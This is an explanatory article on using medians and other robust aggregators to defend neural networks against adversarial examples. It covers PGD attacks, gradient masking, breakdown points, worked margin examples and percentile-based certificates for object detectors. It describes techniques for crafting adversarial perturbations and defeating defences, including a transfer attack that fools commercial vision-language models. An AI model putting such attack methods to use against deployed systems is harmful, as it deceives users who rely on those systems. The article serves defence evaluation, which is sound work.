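# Median and other robust aggregation as a defence against adversarial attacks on neural networks

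## Adversarial attacks, averages and medians: the background

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a deliberate change to the network's input, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the output wrong. Image classifiers are the best-known targets, but networks that process graphs, steer robots or describe pictures in words have the same weakness. Some defences change how the network combines values. Many networks average intermediate values to compute their output, and one extreme value can shift an average a lot while hardly changing a median. If an attack works by making a few of the averaged values extreme, replacing the average with a median should weaken it.

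The argument does not cover attacks that shift every value a little. A defence can also look strong merely because it disrupts the method attackers use to find perturbations. Both problems recur whatever the *aggregator* (the function that turns several values into one) and its *members* (the values that go in).

### Scores and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "car" become probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%. The network picks the class with the highest logit, so an attacker who wants "dog" here has to close the gap of 1 between the "cat" and "dog" logits.

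*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". It showed that an imperceptible, carefully chosen change to a test image could alter a network's prediction. The same altered images also tended to fool networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different data. This is a problem for any defence that combines several models, since the models may fail on the same images.

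Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the usual formal definition. For an original input $x$, a changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example if the network misclassifies it and the distance between the two is at most $\epsilon$. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the common choices:

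- The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value in an ordinary digital image move by up to eight of its 255 brightness steps, all at once.
- The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. It allows larger changes in a few places if the rest of the image stays nearly fixed.
- The L0 distance counts the changed pixels and ignores how far each has moved.

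On a graph, the budget is usually the number of edges the attacker may add or delete. None of these distances matches human perception well, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues defend their use, arguing that a model which fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a more realistic one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a simple sum to explain why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the weights have average size $m$. The attacker raises each pixel value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers each one that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change raises the score, so the total increase is $\epsilon m n$. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of size 0.1 and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the score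 rises by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.17.

Resistance to random noise is poor evidence of resistance to attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. After training with random noise of the same size as the attack, the error rate was still 86% to 90%, while training on attacked images reduced it to 17.9%.

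### Projected gradient descent

A gradient-based attack applies the same idea to a real network, where the weights on the pixels change from one input to the next. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a network with parameters $\theta$ is on an input $x$ with true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to $x$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. Goodfellow and colleagues took one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

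$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. For an L-infinity budget the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
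3. Move every pixel value by $\alpha$, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that has left the budget. A pixel that began at brightness 100 with a budget of 8 goes no higher than 108.
5. Repeat from the second step until the loss stops rising, then try again from another random start.

The attack as written is untargeted: any wrong answer counts. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a class of the attacker's choice instead.

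Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and from adversarially trained ones, which learn from adversarial examples that PGD generates during training, so it does not extend to defences that distort the gradient. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) uses it on openly available vision-language models.

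### Accuracy, access and certificates

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share under attack, and it can be interpreted only if the attack and the budget are stated. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives figures for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The most robust of 98 adversarially trained models has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks. The best ordinary model has 99.5% clean accuracy.

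A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, since a better attack can only lower it. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within the budget can change the output by more than a stated amount, so it can be used to give a lower bound on robust accuracy. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, contrast certificates with empirical defences, which rest on observations about known attacks and often fail against modified ones. Certificates have conditions too, and the guarantee does not apply outside the stated budget. Randomized smoothing, which evaluates a network on many noisy copies of the input, is one way to obtain certificates.

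Attackers also differ in what they know. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries and read the answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then applies it to the target. Transfer attacks still work on current commercial systems. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows an altered picture of a panda that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe as a dog.

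In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows exactly how a particular defence works and designs the attack to defeat it. Carlini and colleagues regard tests without adaptive attacks as close to worthless. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A defence may still keep its random draws secret, as a cipher keeps its key secret, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

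### Gradient masking

The main reason for this severity is gradient masking. A defence masks gradients when it stops them from pointing towards adversarial examples that still exist. PGD then fails and the measured robust accuracy rises, but an attacker using another search method can still find those examples.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine uncertified defences that had been presented at a leading machine-learning conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven depended on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (roughly 8/255), two of the defences had 0% accuracy when used without adversarial training, while the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47%.

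They traced the masking to operations without a usable derivative, to randomness, and to very long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. A median invites suspicion on this score, because only the middle member passes a gradient back to the input. Where an operation has no useful derivative, the attacker can run the network unchanged in the forward direction and substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Against randomness the remedy is expectation over transformation. If the defence applies a random change $t$ to the input before the network $f$ sees it, the attacker uses

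$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

and estimates the right-hand side by averaging gradients over many draws of $t$. A single draw may point almost anywhere; the average gives a usable direction.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds adversarial examples where gradients find none, a larger perturbation budget does not bring more success, or an unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero. Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is sound, though other researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every case of masking.

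The remaining option is to design an attack for each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) did this for thirteen defences and explained why each original evaluation might have missed something. It allowed that some of the underlying techniques may have merit, but only a strong adaptive evaluation could establish that. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about attacks on language models, still described progress on small perturbations as slow and attributed part of the delay to lax evaluation.

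### Where networks average

Averages are used at many points in a neural network's computation. Some systems run the same network on several noisy copies of an input and combine the predictions. Batch normalisation, a common component of image networks, subtracts the mean over the group of inputs that the network processes together. Image classifiers often average local features across the picture. A system can also read a prediction from each of several layers and combine those predictions.

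A graph neural network updates its description of each node by averaging the features of the nodes linked to it. In a citation network, for example, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) observe in *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* that an attacker who adds a false link in effect adds another node's features to that average.

Ensembles combine the outputs of separate models. Averaging those outputs gives some protection against random error, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial attacks. Any argument for using a median must therefore depend on a property that an ordinary average lacks.

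### Robust statistics and the breakdown point

The *mean* is the sum of the members divided by the number of members. The *median* is the middle member after sorting, or the midpoint of the middle two when that number is even. A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed number of members from each end and averages the rest.

In this example, five members have the values 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and an attacker replaces the lowest values with 100. The trimmed mean here drops one member from each end.

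| Members replaced | Values after the attack | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 100 | 23.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6, 100, 100 | 43 | 37 | 6 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 100, 100, 100 | 62.2 | 68.7 | 100 |

Members are often vectors, such as lists of features or class probabilities, and then "the middle" needs a definition. The simplest is to take the median of each coordinate separately, which can give odd results. If three models assign all their probability to three different classes, their outputs are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a set of probabilities at all. The *geometric median* treats each vector as a whole. It is the point $y$ with the smallest total distance to the members:

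$$\arg\min_{y} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert x_j - y \rVert$$

The *medoid* minimises the same sum but has to be one of the members. The mean minimises the sum of *squared* distances, which is why distant members affect it so strongly.

The *breakdown point* is the smallest fraction of members that an attacker must corrupt to move the aggregate arbitrarily far. For the mean of $n$ members, this fraction is $1/n$, which tends to 0 as $n$ grows. One member is enough because adding $c$ to it moves the mean by $c/n$, and the attacker can make $c$ as large as they like. The median stays between the smallest and largest untouched values as long as those values are in the majority. To break it, the attacker must corrupt $\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor$ members, such as 3 of 5 or 51 of 101, a fraction that tends to one half. The geometric median and the medoid share this limit. A trimmed mean breaks once the attacker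 corrupts one more member than it discards at each end, so the one in the table breaks when two members are corrupted.

Counting members can also produce a certificate. Hammoudeh and Lowd ask how many of $T$ members (with $T$ odd) an attacker who corrupts training data can replace before the median exceeds a threshold. If $k$ members start at or below the threshold, the median is safe against $k - \lceil T/2 \rceil$ replacements. With the five values above and a threshold of 5.4, four members start below the threshold, so the median is safe against 4 − 3 = 1 replacement. As the table shows, one replacement lifts the median to 5 and a second lifts it to 6.

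The same statistics are also used in federated learning, where a server combines training updates from many computers. There they defend against participants who send malicious updates, rather than against altered inputs.

A high breakdown point only rules out unlimited movement. Replacing a single value in the table moved the median from 4 to 5, and a smaller shift can change a classifier's decision. Geisler and colleagues therefore treat unbounded corruption as a worst-case analysis and test bounded attacks by experiment. The larger problem is the assumption that most members are untouched. This has a fair chance of holding in a graph, where a false edge adds one bad neighbour. But a perturbation spread over a whole image reaches every noisy copy, every layer and every model in an ensemble. If it raises all five members by 1, the median and the mean both rise by 1.

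## A worked example: attacking the mean and the median of five predictions

Suppose five members classify the same image. Each member's *margin* is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class, so a positive margin means that the member is right. The system combines the five margins and answers correctly if the result is above zero. This simplifies real systems a little, because many take the median of each class's logits separately, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences.

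| Situation | Margins | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 3 |
| One member pushed down by 20 | 1, 2, 3, 4, −15 | −1 | 2 |
| Every member pushed down by 4 | −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Different members, no attack | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 10, 10 | 4.06 | 0.1 |
| Three of them pushed down by 0.2 | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 10, 10 | 3.94 | −0.1 |

An attacker who controls only the last member can push its margin from 5 to −15. The mean then drops to −1, so a system that uses the mean gets the image wrong, while the median falls only from 3 to 2. The median would still be 2 if the attacker pushed the last margin to −1,000.

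Lowering every member's margin by 4 defeats both the mean and the median, although no margin falls below −3. The margins keep their order and spacing, so there is no outlier to discard. A trimmed mean or a geometric median would also fall by 4.

The last two rows show a case where the median is the weaker choice. Three members are barely right and two are right by a wide margin. Those two outweigh the others in the mean, but in the median they count only as two members on the right side of zero, so small changes to the other three are enough to flip the median.

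Suppose the attacker can lower the members' margins by some total amount, divided freely among them. To make the mean negative, that total has to exceed the sum of all five margins, which is 15 for the first set and 20.3 for the second. To make the median negative, it only has to exceed the sum of the three smallest margins, which is 6 for the first set and 0.3 for the second. If all the margins start out positive, this attacker always needs a smaller total to make the median negative than to make the mean negative. The median has an advantage only if something prevents the attacker from reaching three members, or makes some members much easier to move than others.

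The counting certificate of Hammoudeh and Lowd gives the same answer for both sets because it ignores how close the margins are to zero. All five margins are above zero in each set, so the median is safe against 5 − 3 = 2 replacements. Hammoudeh and Lowd also give a version in which members have different replacement costs. Their example has values of 2 to 6, costs of 3 to 7 and a threshold of 5.4. The attacker must replace two of the four values below the threshold, and the two lowest costs among them add up to 3 + 4 = 7, so the median is safe against any whole-number budget up to 6.

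The attack on a single member also depends on logits having no limit. If the members output probabilities, each margin lies between −1 and 1. With five margins of 0.9, an attacker who drives one of them to −1 lowers the mean only to 0.52.

### The gradient of a mean and of a median

Write $m_i(x)$ for the margin of member $i$ on input $x$. The gradient of the mean is the average of the members' gradients:

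$$\nabla_x \left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} m_i(x)\right) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

The gradient of the median is the gradient of one member:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathrm{med}(x) = \nabla_x m_{(3)}(x)$$

where $m_{(3)}$ is the third-smallest margin. A small enough change to the input leaves the order of the members as it was, so the median moves exactly as the middle member does. The other four contribute nothing. A trimmed mean that drops one member at each end falls in between, with the average gradient of the middle three.

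The median's gradient jumps when another member becomes the middle one. Suppose the margins are again 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker moves the input a distance $t$ in a direction that lowers the margin of 3 by $t$, raises the margin of 2 by $t$ and leaves the others unchanged. The median falls until $t = 0.5$, where the two moving margins meet at 2.5. After that the rising member is in the middle, so at $t = 0.6$ the median has risen to 2.6. Its slope has switched from −1 to +1, and PGD with a fixed step size can step back and forth across the meeting point. Another direction may lower both of these margins, but the median's gradient at any one point depends on only one of them.

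An attacker who knows about the median can avoid using its gradient. They can lower the three smallest margins together, which uses three gradients at each step, or compute the median in the forward pass and substitute the mean's gradient in the backward pass.

### A median over random noise

Some defences create their members by adding random noise to the input. Each draw $t$ of the noise gives a margin $m(x,t)$, and the defence estimates the median $q(x)$ over all possible draws. The gradient of that median is

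$$\nabla_x\, q(x) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x m(x,t) \mid m(x,t) = q(x)\right]$$

The gradient of the median is the average of the member gradients over the draws whose margin equals the median. *Estimating Quantile Sensitivities* (Hong, 2009) proved this for quantiles in general, provided the margins have a continuous density near the quantile. *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* (Tasche, 2000) had already given conditions under which it holds for weighted sums, such as the value of a portfolio.

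The formula follows from counting the draws that cross the median. *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient* (Au and Cao, 2025) takes the same approach to the probability that an engineering system fails. Raising one pixel value by a tiny amount $\Delta$ changes a draw's margin by $G\Delta$, where $G$ is the margin's rate of change, so only draws very close to the median can cross it. If the density of draws there is $p$, the net share crossing upwards is $p\,\mathbb{E}[G \mid m = q]\,\Delta$. The median must then move until half the draws are on each side again. Moving it by $s$ passes a share $p s$ of the draws. Setting the two shares equal cancels $p$ and gives $s = \mathbb{E}[G \mid m = q]\,\Delta$.

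In practice no draw lands exactly on the median, so the obvious way to estimate the median's gradient is to take $n$ draws and use the gradient of the middle one. Hong showed that this estimate is right on average when $n$ is large, but can stay noisy however large $n$ becomes. In one of Hong's examples, in the notation used here, the margin is $xA + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent standard normal variables. The median is 0 for every $x$, so its true derivative is 0. But at $x = 1$ the derivative of the middle draw has a standard deviation of about 0.71, whether there are a thousand draws or a million. The derivative of the mean has a standard deviation of 0.1 with 100 draws, and this keeps shrinking as more draws are added.

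The noise persists because many different draws can have a margin equal to the median and still have different gradients. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) identifies the same cause. The problem should be severe for image noise, which has thousands of dimensions.

The attacker therefore needs many medians, not just more draws for a single one. Hong splits the draws into batches, takes the gradient of the middle draw in each batch and averages the results. In the example, 2,500 draws in 50 batches of 50 reduce the standard deviation to about 0.10, compared with 0.02 for the mean of the same draws. Au and Cao's alternative, kernel smoothing, uses all the draws in a band around the threshold and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Widening the band reduces noise but increases bias. If the attacker takes the weighted average of the gradients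 and widens the band until every draw counts equally, the result is the gradient of the mean.

Both methods converge slowly. According to *Conditional Monte Carlo Estimation of Quantile Sensitivities*, the error after $n$ draws shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/3}$ with batches and $n^{-2/5}$ with a kernel, compared with the usual $n^{-1/2}$ for a mean. To cut the error to a tenth, the attacker needs 100 times as many draws for a mean, at least about 320 times as many for a median with a kernel, and at least 1,000 times as many for a median with batches. The extra draws take computing time, but they do not remove any adversarial examples.

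### Sampling in stochastic networks

How much does a noisy direction hurt an attack on a real network? Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, studied networks that use random weights, random input noise or random dropout and average the predictions over several draws. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ on one set of draws, and the network then classifies the altered image with a fresh set. If the margins are linear in the input, the attack fails exactly when, for every wrong class,

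$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\lVert \nabla_x\,\text{margin} \rVert \cos\alpha} > \lVert \delta \rVert$$

where the margin and its gradient come from the fresh draws, and $\alpha$ is the angle between the attack and the direction that lowers that margin fastest. With a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 2, a perfectly aligned attack needs a length of 1.5. If the cosine is 0.25, it needs a length of 6. If the cosine is zero or negative, no length is enough.

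Averaging over more draws makes the attack direction less random and the angle smaller. Däubener and Fischer tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with an adversarially trained network whose last layer they made random. The paper gives the L-infinity budget as 8/225, probably a typo for 8/255.

| Draws used for the attack | Robust accuracy | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
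| 1 | 48.0% | 0.203 |
| 5 | 45.0% | 0.255 |
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.268 |

These cosines are larger than chance would produce, since two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. Even a direction computed from a single draw lowers the margin on draws the attacker has never seen.

The number of draws the defender used hardly mattered. Against attacks that used 100 draws, a CIFAR-10 network with heavy dropout had 47.2% robust accuracy with one draw per prediction and 47.0% with 100. Fewer draws increase the angle but also lengthen the gradient, and the two effects roughly cancel.

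Däubener and Fischer also conclude that the attacker cannot fully remove the effect of randomness, because the fresh draws are still random however well the attacker has averaged. Networks whose predictions varied more kept higher robust accuracy, even under 100-step PGD. Däubener and Fischer attribute this robustness to the difficulty of finding the best attack direction, and distinguish it from a certified radius within which the prediction cannot change. All their networks average their predictions, so the figures do not carry over directly to a median, whose gradient can be much noisier for the same number of draws.

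### Three obstacles to an attack

An attack on a median can fail because it affects too few members, because no allowed perturbation moves a majority of them at once, or because such a perturbation exists but the attacker has not found it. Only the first two reasons limit which adversarial examples exist.

Bounded influence, the protection against a corrupted minority, is the easiest of these to guarantee. In *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted*, Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019) obtain it by giving each member only some of the input features. If 900 features are split evenly among nine members with no overlap, each changed feature affects only one member, so an attacker must change at least five features to reach a majority. Mesterharm and colleagues combine the members by majority vote, which for two classes and an odd number of members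 gives the same answer as the sign of the median margin. Each corrupted member reduces the correct class's lead by at most two votes, because that class loses one vote and its strongest rival gains one. In a test with 25 members on recognising italic letters, the error rate was about 6% without an attack and at most about 10% with five corrupted features.

The drawback is that each member receives less of the input. Tolerating twice as many corrupted features means roughly halving the number of features per member. The guarantee also requires most features to be untouched, but an L-infinity attack may change every pixel and so reach all nine members. Against such attacks, Mesterharm and colleagues suggest building the members with a learning method that already tolerates small changes.

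An attacker who can influence all five members must still push three of their margins below zero with one perturbation to flip the median. The difficulty depends on the members' gradients. The next table gives the smallest L2 change to the input that flips each aggregate when all five margins start at 1 and change linearly with the input.

| Members' gradients | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All identical, length 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
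| At right angles to each other, length 1 | 2.24 | 1.73 |
| At right angles, one of length 20 and four of length 1 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

The mean and the median are equally easy to attack when the members' gradients are identical. Gradients at right angles make both harder to attack, but they help the mean more, because the smallest change that flips the mean is spread over five directions and the smallest change that flips the median is spread over only three. The median is stronger in the last row because one member is far more sensitive than the rest. The attacker can flip the mean by driving that member's prediction far below zero, but still has to move two others to flip the median. Differences between members therefore don't favour the median by themselves, but it is the better choice if a few members are unusually easy to move.

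A harder search is the obstacle easiest to mistake for robustness. *Stochastic Security* (2020) proposed a purification defence, which alters an image in many small random steps before classifying it, and recommended judging any random defence by its average output over many runs. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tested a version of that defence on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Its robust accuracy was 49.8% when the attack used approximate gradients, as earlier evaluations had done to save memory, but only 6.08% when the attack used exact gradients. Both attacks averaged over 20 draws, so most of the apparent robustness came from the poor approximation.

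Du and colleagues also varied the number of runs that the defender averages. For a purification defence based on a diffusion model, going from 1 run to 50 raised robust accuracy from 55.5% to 61.6% under an older attack but lowered it from 45.7% to 42.8% under the exact-gradient attack. Averaging more runs makes the result for each image more reliably match the majority outcome, whether that outcome is right or wrong. The same holds for a median, so adding members gives no protection once the attacker has moved most of them.

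Averaging over random draws does not help if the defence is not random. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) makes this point about a defence that distorts the scores an attacker can see, where averaging reduces variance but does not remove a fixed bias in the gradient direction. A median over the layers of a network is deterministic too, and its gradient still changes abruptly. Researchers have measured the resulting gradient masking in CrossMax, which takes a robust vote among the layers of an image classifier.

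### The shared-shift limit

Bounded influence and the majority requirement protect the median only if no single perturbation within the budget can move most members in the same direction, far enough to change their answers. If such a perturbation exists, it defeats the median regardless of the median's breakdown point.

Noisy or transformed copies of one image are unlikely to meet this condition, because the same network processes all of them. The positive cosines that Däubener and Fischer measured suggest that their predictions move together. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested random transformations of the input to a network that labels every pixel of an image. Once the attacker averaged gradients over 10 draws, random changes of colour and conversion to greyscale gave no extra robustness, and random blur and JPEG compression gave very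 little. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) likewise attributes the apparent benefit of random preprocessing to obscured gradients, which attackers overcome with perturbations that survive the transformations.

These experiments did not use medians, but a perturbation that survives most of the random transformations puts most members, and therefore the median, on the wrong side of zero. Separately trained networks may differ more in their responses, although adversarial examples often transfer between them too. The condition is most plausible when the attacker's budget is too small to affect most members, as when the attacker can corrupt only a few features or add only a few false edges to a graph.

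## Object detection: the median of predictions on noisy images

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and labels it. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defends a detector by running it on many noisy copies of the image and taking the median of each box coordinate. A perturbation can still move all of these predictions together, and the median with them. But if the noise is large compared with the perturbation, there is a provable limit on how far the median can move.

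### Randomized smoothing

The proof builds on randomized smoothing, originally a method for classifiers. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the class with the most votes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a tight guarantee for this procedure.

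A perturbation $\delta$ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. A class that wins a share $p$ of the votes on the original image wins at least

$$p' \ge \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

on the attacked one. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

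In the worst case, where the class loses the most votes, a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ separates it from the other classes. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and 92.5% of the votes for the class, that boundary lies 1.44 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 0.36. A perturbation of length 0.36 straight towards the boundary moves the image onto it and leaves the class with half the votes.

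The guarantee holds for every perturbation of that length, however the attacker finds it, so gradient masking cannot inflate the guarantee. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy against L2 perturbations shorter than 0.5, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

### Why the mean gets a loose certificate

A box coordinate is a number of pixels, not a vote. The obvious aggregator is the mean over the noise, $g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+G)]$, where $f$ is the network's output and $G$ is the Gaussian noise. If every output lies between $l$ and $u$, rescaling the outputs to between 0 and 1 gives a bound of the same kind:

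$$g(x+\delta) \le l + (u-l)\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right) + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The lower bound has a minus sign in front of the last fraction.

A box edge at pixel 200 in an image 400 pixels wide has a rescaled mean of 0.5. With the perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 0.36$ and noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ that Chiang and colleagues used in their experiments, the upper bound is $400 \times \Phi(1.44) = 370$ and the lower bound is 30. A certificate of ±170 pixels is almost useless. The interval also depends on where the edge is. For an edge at pixel 20, it runs from about 0 to 168. If the outputs have no upper or lower limit, there is no finite bound.

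The formula uses only the mean and the range of possible outputs, so the interval would be just as wide even if the predicted edge were within a few pixels of 200 for every noisy copy.

### The percentile bound

Chiang and colleagues replace the mean with a percentile of the noisy predictions. They define two versions:

$$\underline{h}_p(x) = \sup\{y : \mathbb{P}[f(x+G) \le y] \le p\}$$

$$\overline{h}_p(x) = \inf\{y : \mathbb{P}[f(x+G) \le y] \ge p\}$$

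The two agree when the predictions have a continuous distribution without gaps, and the distinction matters mainly for discrete outputs such as labels. With $p = 0.5$, both give the median. Writing $h_p$ for either version, the central result is that for every perturbation with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon$,

$$\underline{h}_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le \overline{h}_{\overline{p}}(x)$$

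where

$$\underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, so with $\epsilon/\sigma = 1.44$ the median prediction on the attacked image must lie between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the predictions on the original image.

The proof turns the numerical output back into a vote. For the upper bound it goes as follows.

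1. Let $\Lambda$ be the 92.5th percentile of the noisy predictions on the original image.
2. Replace each prediction with an indicator, which is 1 if the prediction is at or below $\Lambda$ and 0 otherwise. The mean of this indicator is the share of predictions at or below $\Lambda$, which is at least 92.5%.
3. The indicator lies between 0 and 1 however large the predictions themselves are, so the limit on vote shares applies to it. A perturbation shorter than 0.36 lowers $\Phi^{-1}$ of the share by less than 1.44, so it stays above 0.
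4. Since $\Phi(0) = 0.5$, at least half of the predictions on the attacked image are still at or below $\Lambda$. The median therefore cannot exceed $\Lambda$.

The same argument with the inequalities reversed gives the lower bound.

If the noisy predictions of the edge at pixel 200 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles lie 1.44 standard deviations from the median. The certified limit on the median's shift is therefore ±7.2 pixels, compared with ±170 for the mean.

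The proof does not require most of the predictions to stay where they were. Suppose the detector is linear near the image, and the edge moves by 20 pixels for each unit of L2 distance in the most sensitive direction. Noise of 0.25 then produces the standard deviation of 5 pixels, and a perturbation of 0.36 in that direction moves every noisy prediction by 7.2 pixels. Both the median and the mean therefore move by 7.2 pixels, the full amount that the certificate allows.

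The median's breakdown point of one half also overstates its robustness here, because an attack within the budget can turn a 7.5% share of predictions into a 50% share. For a narrow certificate, the defender therefore needs fewer than 7.5% of the predictions on the *original* image to be wildly wrong in either direction.

A mean can have a tighter bound than ±170. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) bounds a mean using the whole distribution of outputs. If the defender knew that the predictions followed exactly the normal distribution above, this approach would give the mean the same ±7.2 bound as the median. In practice the defender has only a sample, so the tails are uncertain, and the mean's bound depends on how far out they go, while the median's doesn't. With 2,000 draws and 99.999% confidence, up to about 0.6% of the predictions could lie beyond the largest one in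 the sample. An attack could raise that share to about 14%, and if those predictions were all at pixel 400, the mean would move roughly 25 pixels further.

### Turning boxes into numbers that can be sorted

A detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy of the image to the next. If the detector misses the first of three cars in one copy, the second car's box becomes the first in that list, and a median over the first boxes combines coordinates from two cars. Chiang and colleagues reorganise the detector's output without changing the detector.

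The method sorts the boxes either by location or by objectness, which is the detector's confidence that a box contains an object. It also keeps a separate list of boxes for each label, for each cell of a three-by-three grid over the image, or for each combination of the two. When the lists are separated by label, a dog detected in only some of the noisy copies does not change the list of cars. The method pads lists that are too short with infinite values, so an infinite upper bound means an attack might make the box disappear.

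The other addition is a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise before the image reaches the detector. The proof holds for any function $f$, so $f$ can consist of the denoiser followed by the detector. The denoiser makes the predictions vary less, which narrows the gap between the percentiles, and the detector doesn't need to be retrained. Chiang and colleagues used a convolutional denoiser. More recent work on classifiers, such as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), uses diffusion models for this step.

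Each box has four coordinates and a label, and the method treats the label as a fifth number. The label counts as certified only if its upper and lower bounds are equal. Chiang and colleagues test the box by its intersection over union with the true box (the area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover). They compute this for all 16 combinations of upper and lower bounds on the four coordinates, and certify the box only if the lowest result is above 0.5.

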